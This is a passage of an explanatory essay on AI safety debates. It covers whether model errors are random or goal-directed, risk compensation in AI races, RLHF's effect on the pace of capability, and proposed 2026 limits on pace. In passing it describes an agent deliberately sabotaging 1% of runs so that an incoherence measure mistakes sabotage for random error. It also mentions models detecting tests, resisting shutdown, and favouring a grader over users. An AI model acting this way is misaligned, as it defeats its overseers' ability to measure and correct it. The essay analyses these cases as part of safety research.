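The clearest finding was that errors in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more random. Telling a model to reason for longer usually made its errors less random, but this effect was much smaller. Averaging several answers also reduced the randomness, but an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

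Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions randomness stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it consistently.

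Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. Their example is an AI system that is trying to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still expect problems when developers train for badly chosen goals, so they think research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

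Critics replied that the measure doesn't capture whether a model is pursuing a goal. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a skilled poker player who bluffs at random, as good strategy requires, can count as incoherent. The small networks' bias also came from a lack of skill, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled system would try to do. Even the result from comparing long and short attempts has another possible explanation, since some questions may allow more plausible wrong answers at the end of a long argument.

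The formula shows how serious the first objection is. Suppose an agent works perfectly in 99% of runs and deliberately sabotages the other 1%. If the researchers can't see what triggers the sabotage, the agent's incoherence is 0.99, almost the highest possible score, so the measure would treat deliberate sabotage as random error.

Hägele and colleagues revised their summary after the criticism to clarify that they measured only the share of error that comes from variance. The study still has some bearing on the dispute. If models usually became skilled at pursuing goals before they acquired the right ones, their failures should often be consistent, and many of the failures in the study weren't. But the tasks had clear right answers that matched what developers had trained for, so they were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal.

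### What would count as evidence for each side?

A fair test would follow a skill and a behaviour out of the same training and into the same unfamiliar setting. For each one, researchers could calculate

carry-over = improvement in the new setting / improvement in the training setting.

Suppose training on office work raises a model's success rate from 40% to 80% in the office and from 40% to 70% in a laboratory. The carry-over is the laboratory gain divided by the office gain, which is 30/40, or 0.75. If the same training raises the model's honesty from 40% to 80% in the office but only from 40% to 50% in the laboratory, the carry-over for honesty is 0.25. Because each ratio compares gains in the same quality, this partly avoids the problem that capability and trustworthiness have no common unit.

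Soares and Yudkowsky's argument would be stronger if good behaviour began to carry over to new situations much less well than skill as models grew more capable, especially if several kinds of good behaviour failed at once after a jump in ability. It would also be stronger if models that had accepted shutdown in every training setting began to resist it in new ones, or if models consistently chose the grader's wishes over the user's when the two conflicted.

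Pope and Millidge's view would gain support if alignment methods kept working through large jumps in capability without much repair, and if honesty training in one field also worked in fields where the model had more expertise than its supervisors. Researchers can partly simulate the second condition by using supervisors with less expertise than the model and then having experts check the results.

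Soares names a few things that could change his mind, including a better technical understanding of intelligence and models that pass important thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he doesn't say in advance which thresholds, and he admits that people have already seen most of the warning signs he expects. That makes his prediction hard to refute early enough to matter. The optimists have a similar problem, because every success they can cite so far involves behaviour that people could check.

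## Does safety work that makes models more useful also speed up the race?

An alignment method could work in every new setting and still leave the world no safer. AI companies compete to release the strongest models, and a method that makes a model both safer and more useful gives them a reason to sell that model more widely or start building a stronger one sooner. The added risk may cancel out the whole safety gain.

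### Spending the safety gain on capability

Suppose a safety method halves the risk per unit of capability, *r*, and the developer responds by tripling the capability it deploys, *q*. Total risk, *r* × *q*, then rises by 50%, as the refund agent's daily mistakes did.

Tripling is plausible because many customers have a minimum standard. If hospitals refuse to buy a model that errs more than 1% of the time, cutting its error rate from 2% to 1% makes them potential customers.

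More generally, suppose deployment grows in proportion to *r*^(−*e*), where *e* measures how strongly developers respond to lower risk. Total risk is then proportional to *r*^(1 − *e*). Halving *r* reduces total risk by only 29% if *e* is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if *e* is 1, and raises it by half, as in the example, if *e* is about 1.6.

When people respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, economists call it risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as examples, where the added risk is not enough to cancel the benefit. The group expects a stronger response in AI, because companies will accept extra danger to beat their rivals.

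### The safety-performance tradeoff model

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this problem formally in a 2022 working paper. In their model, competing companies each choose a point on a curve of the best performance available at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, making the same performance safer. Companies can then keep their performance and be safer, or move along the curve towards more performance.

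A much simpler version with a single developer and invented numbers shows how this can go. Let *x* be performance, and let each unit of performance add *a* to the probability of disaster. In a disaster, the developer loses its product and also suffers a further loss *L*. Its expected profit is

*x*(1 − *ax*) − *L* × *ax*,

which is highest at

*x* = (1 − *aL*) / (2*a*).

The developer chooses this level unless it exceeds the performance boundary, which is the most that current technology can deliver. Here the boundary is 10.

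| Risk per unit of performance (*a*) | Careless developer (*L* = 0): performance | Careless developer: risk of disaster | Careful developer (*L* = 8): performance | Careful developer: risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 6 | 30% |
| 2% | 10 | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 5% | 10 | 5% |

The first halving of *a* leaves the careless developer's risk unchanged, because that developer responds by doubling performance. The same halving triples the careful developer's risk, because a product that was barely worth the danger becomes attractive. Once performance reaches the boundary, every further improvement in safety lowers the risk.

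Modeling Cooperation draws similar lessons from the full model. Small safety improvements may help most when companies are reckless, since those companies already take as much risk as the model allows and can't offset the gain by taking more. When companies are fairly careful, only the largest improvements are sure to help.

The increase in the careful developer's risk is less typical. In the full model, a breakthrough raises total risk only if it makes systems safer at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The more serious prediction is that competition will cancel out much or all of a safety gain.

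The boundary also moves. The model does not account for the possibility that a safety improvement helps researchers build stronger systems, in which case some risk compensation would occur even at the boundary.

Other models of AI races also give reason for doubt. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. In that model, a method that lowered the risk could prolong a race that the firms would otherwise have stopped out of fear. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers may fail to increase safety unless those developers care much more about safety than their competitors do.

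These results depend on assumptions about how companies behave, but there is a little experimental evidence on how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) asked participants to choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and its main finding was that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. Giving every competitor the same safety method wouldn't change who is behind. Executives' decisions are very different from those in a laboratory game, though, because executives also answer to regulators, staff and courts.

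### Did RLHF bring powerful AI closer?

Safety researchers developed RLHF, and it also made models much easier to sell. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers have to build basic solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious proposals, such as debate between models, need many of the same ingredients.

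Christiano thought RLHF had done little to speed up the race, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have let people underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed.

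Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with at least half of the impact of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure once he realised that Habryka was treating it as 2–5% of a total AI investment of $200–500 billion. But Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI only 1 to 4 weeks closer, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. If RLHF accounted for half of that, Habryka's estimate for RLHF's share would be 4 to 8 weeks.

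Much of the disagreement was about whether OpenAI could have made an equally successful chatbot by supervised fine-tuning on good conversations. Christiano thought it could have. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka thought RLHF was much better at stopping a model from saying things that would embarrass its developer, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

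Habryka's best evidence was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney could be aggressive towards users, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable". Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the example is weak evidence about RLHF.

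Habryka seems right that better-behaved models attracted money and users. It is less clear that such models would have arrived much later without RLHF. He pointed out that only Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from the same circle, had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, but a company with a strong enough incentive could have found another way to make models behave better. A difference of a few weeks also matters less than his other worry, that ChatGPT brought in more competitors, some of them less careful, and made AI harder to regulate.

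### Should safety research avoid adding capability?

If useful safety methods speed up the race, researchers could choose methods that add as little general capability as possible. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) makes a similar proposal, that researchers report any added capability next to the safety result. It compares a starting model, A, with two improved versions. Model B is safer than A but no more capable, while model C is as safe as B and more capable than A. Reporting only the safety scores would make B and C look equally good. The paper calls the added capability an externality, by analogy with pollution.

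They acknowledge that a model that understands the world better is less likely to cause harm by accident, and that a strong AI system could help people make wiser decisions. But they think the overall effect of extra capability is uncertain, so safety researchers shouldn't count on it to reduce risk. The later complaint about safetywashing applies the same reasoning to safety tests.

One objection is that some safety research needs capable models. Christiano had expected methods such as debate to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but they turned out to need models about 100 times larger. He recognized that this also counts against his argument, since researchers could have worked on something else until others built those models.

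*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) instead recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. For example, a model whose reasoning people can read may perform worse than one whose reasoning they can't. Closing that gap improves the safe design without letting developers do anything they couldn't already do with the unsafe one. Work that removes an alignment tax should therefore speed up the race less than work that produces an alignment bonus. Hendrycks and Mazeika's accounting would not show this difference if it compared the improved safe design only with its own earlier version.

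### The case that each helps the other

In OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately. He wrote that the two are correlated in many ways and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, so he was not claiming that improving models would be enough to make them safe.

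Altman didn't say how anyone would measure that ratio, or what OpenAI would do if it fell. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the company to an oil producer that keeps pumping while promising to act superbly once climate change becomes a crisis. Even if the producer means it, its profits may lead it to keep waiting for a kind of proof that never arrives. This is a fair criticism of any commitment without a date or a threshold.

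Altman's argument works best if customers reward trustworthiness, since developers would then have a commercial reason to raise the ratio. There is little direct evidence on whether buyers do this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that safety is a major reason organisations have been slow to adopt AI in high-stakes work. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests. This suggests that developers can make money from dependable systems, but also that such systems will spread further, which is the first step in risk compensation.

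Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks companies are under strong pressure to copy good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in telling this story, and most of it concerns employees. He also admits that being ahead gives a company more influence but speeds up the whole field.

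The market can also work against safety. Users enjoyed the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that reckless companies release strong models sooner while cautious ones lose revenue when they refuse profitable contracts, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Buyers can notice a wrong dose or a leaked password, and many will pay to avoid such failures. They have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and they can't easily tell whether a model would misbehave in a situation they have never seen.

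### Limits on pace

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* concluded that competition on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow capability growth so that risk prevention could keep up. Part 2, published on 30 November, outlines a law for the leading developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it would be unworkable and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

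The law would also limit the pace directly. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei had considered capping the computing power companies use for capability research. He now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without corresponding gains in safety and security, because this rewards developers for making models safer.

Such a rule would still let developers use a safety gain to increase capability, but only up to a point. In the example at the start, a regulator that held *r* × *q* constant would let the developer double its deployment after halving *r*, but not triple it. The regulator would need a good estimate of *r*, which is hard to get when models can detect tests. Evaluators inside the companies could help with this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

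Anthropic has applied some of these limits to itself. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and it postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is far short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and describes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. If a developer finishes a stronger model every 60 days, a 14-day wait leaves each model 46 days to work on its successor, but a 60-day wait would leave no time for that work.

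The gap between the two figures fits the theory of a race, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would slow them all. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) observed that there were no new laws by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits on capability, to be raised only as developers prove their safeguards, but Parekh notes that they did not specify a waiting period or an enforcer.

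### Who would gain from a slower race?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competition. Sacks argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. A $50 million bill would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $100 million.

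Sacks was particularly concerned about the many small, customised models that businesses use. Parekh reports that the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most of those models should be exempt. The objection is stronger for a start-up that wants to catch up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies calling for a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself. A leading company does have something to gain if everyone slows down together. That is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to write the thresholds, but it doesn't show that thresholds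 wouldn't work.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks had said in September that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline them. In the simplified model, liability would raise *L*, the developer's own loss in a disaster. With *a* at 10%, raising *L* from 0 to 8 cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so liability deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

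Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the focus on capability. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly AI affects society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They think slowing down can provide useful time, but that highly capable models will be widely available anyway. They therefore want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms, which they consider the most neglected defence.

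If they are right, developers can't use up a safety gain as fast as the invented example assumes, because a hospital may take years to change how it works even after a model becomes good enough. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost at once. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and are testing it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. In November, however, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so AI can apparently speed up a company's research a great deal before it can do that research alone.
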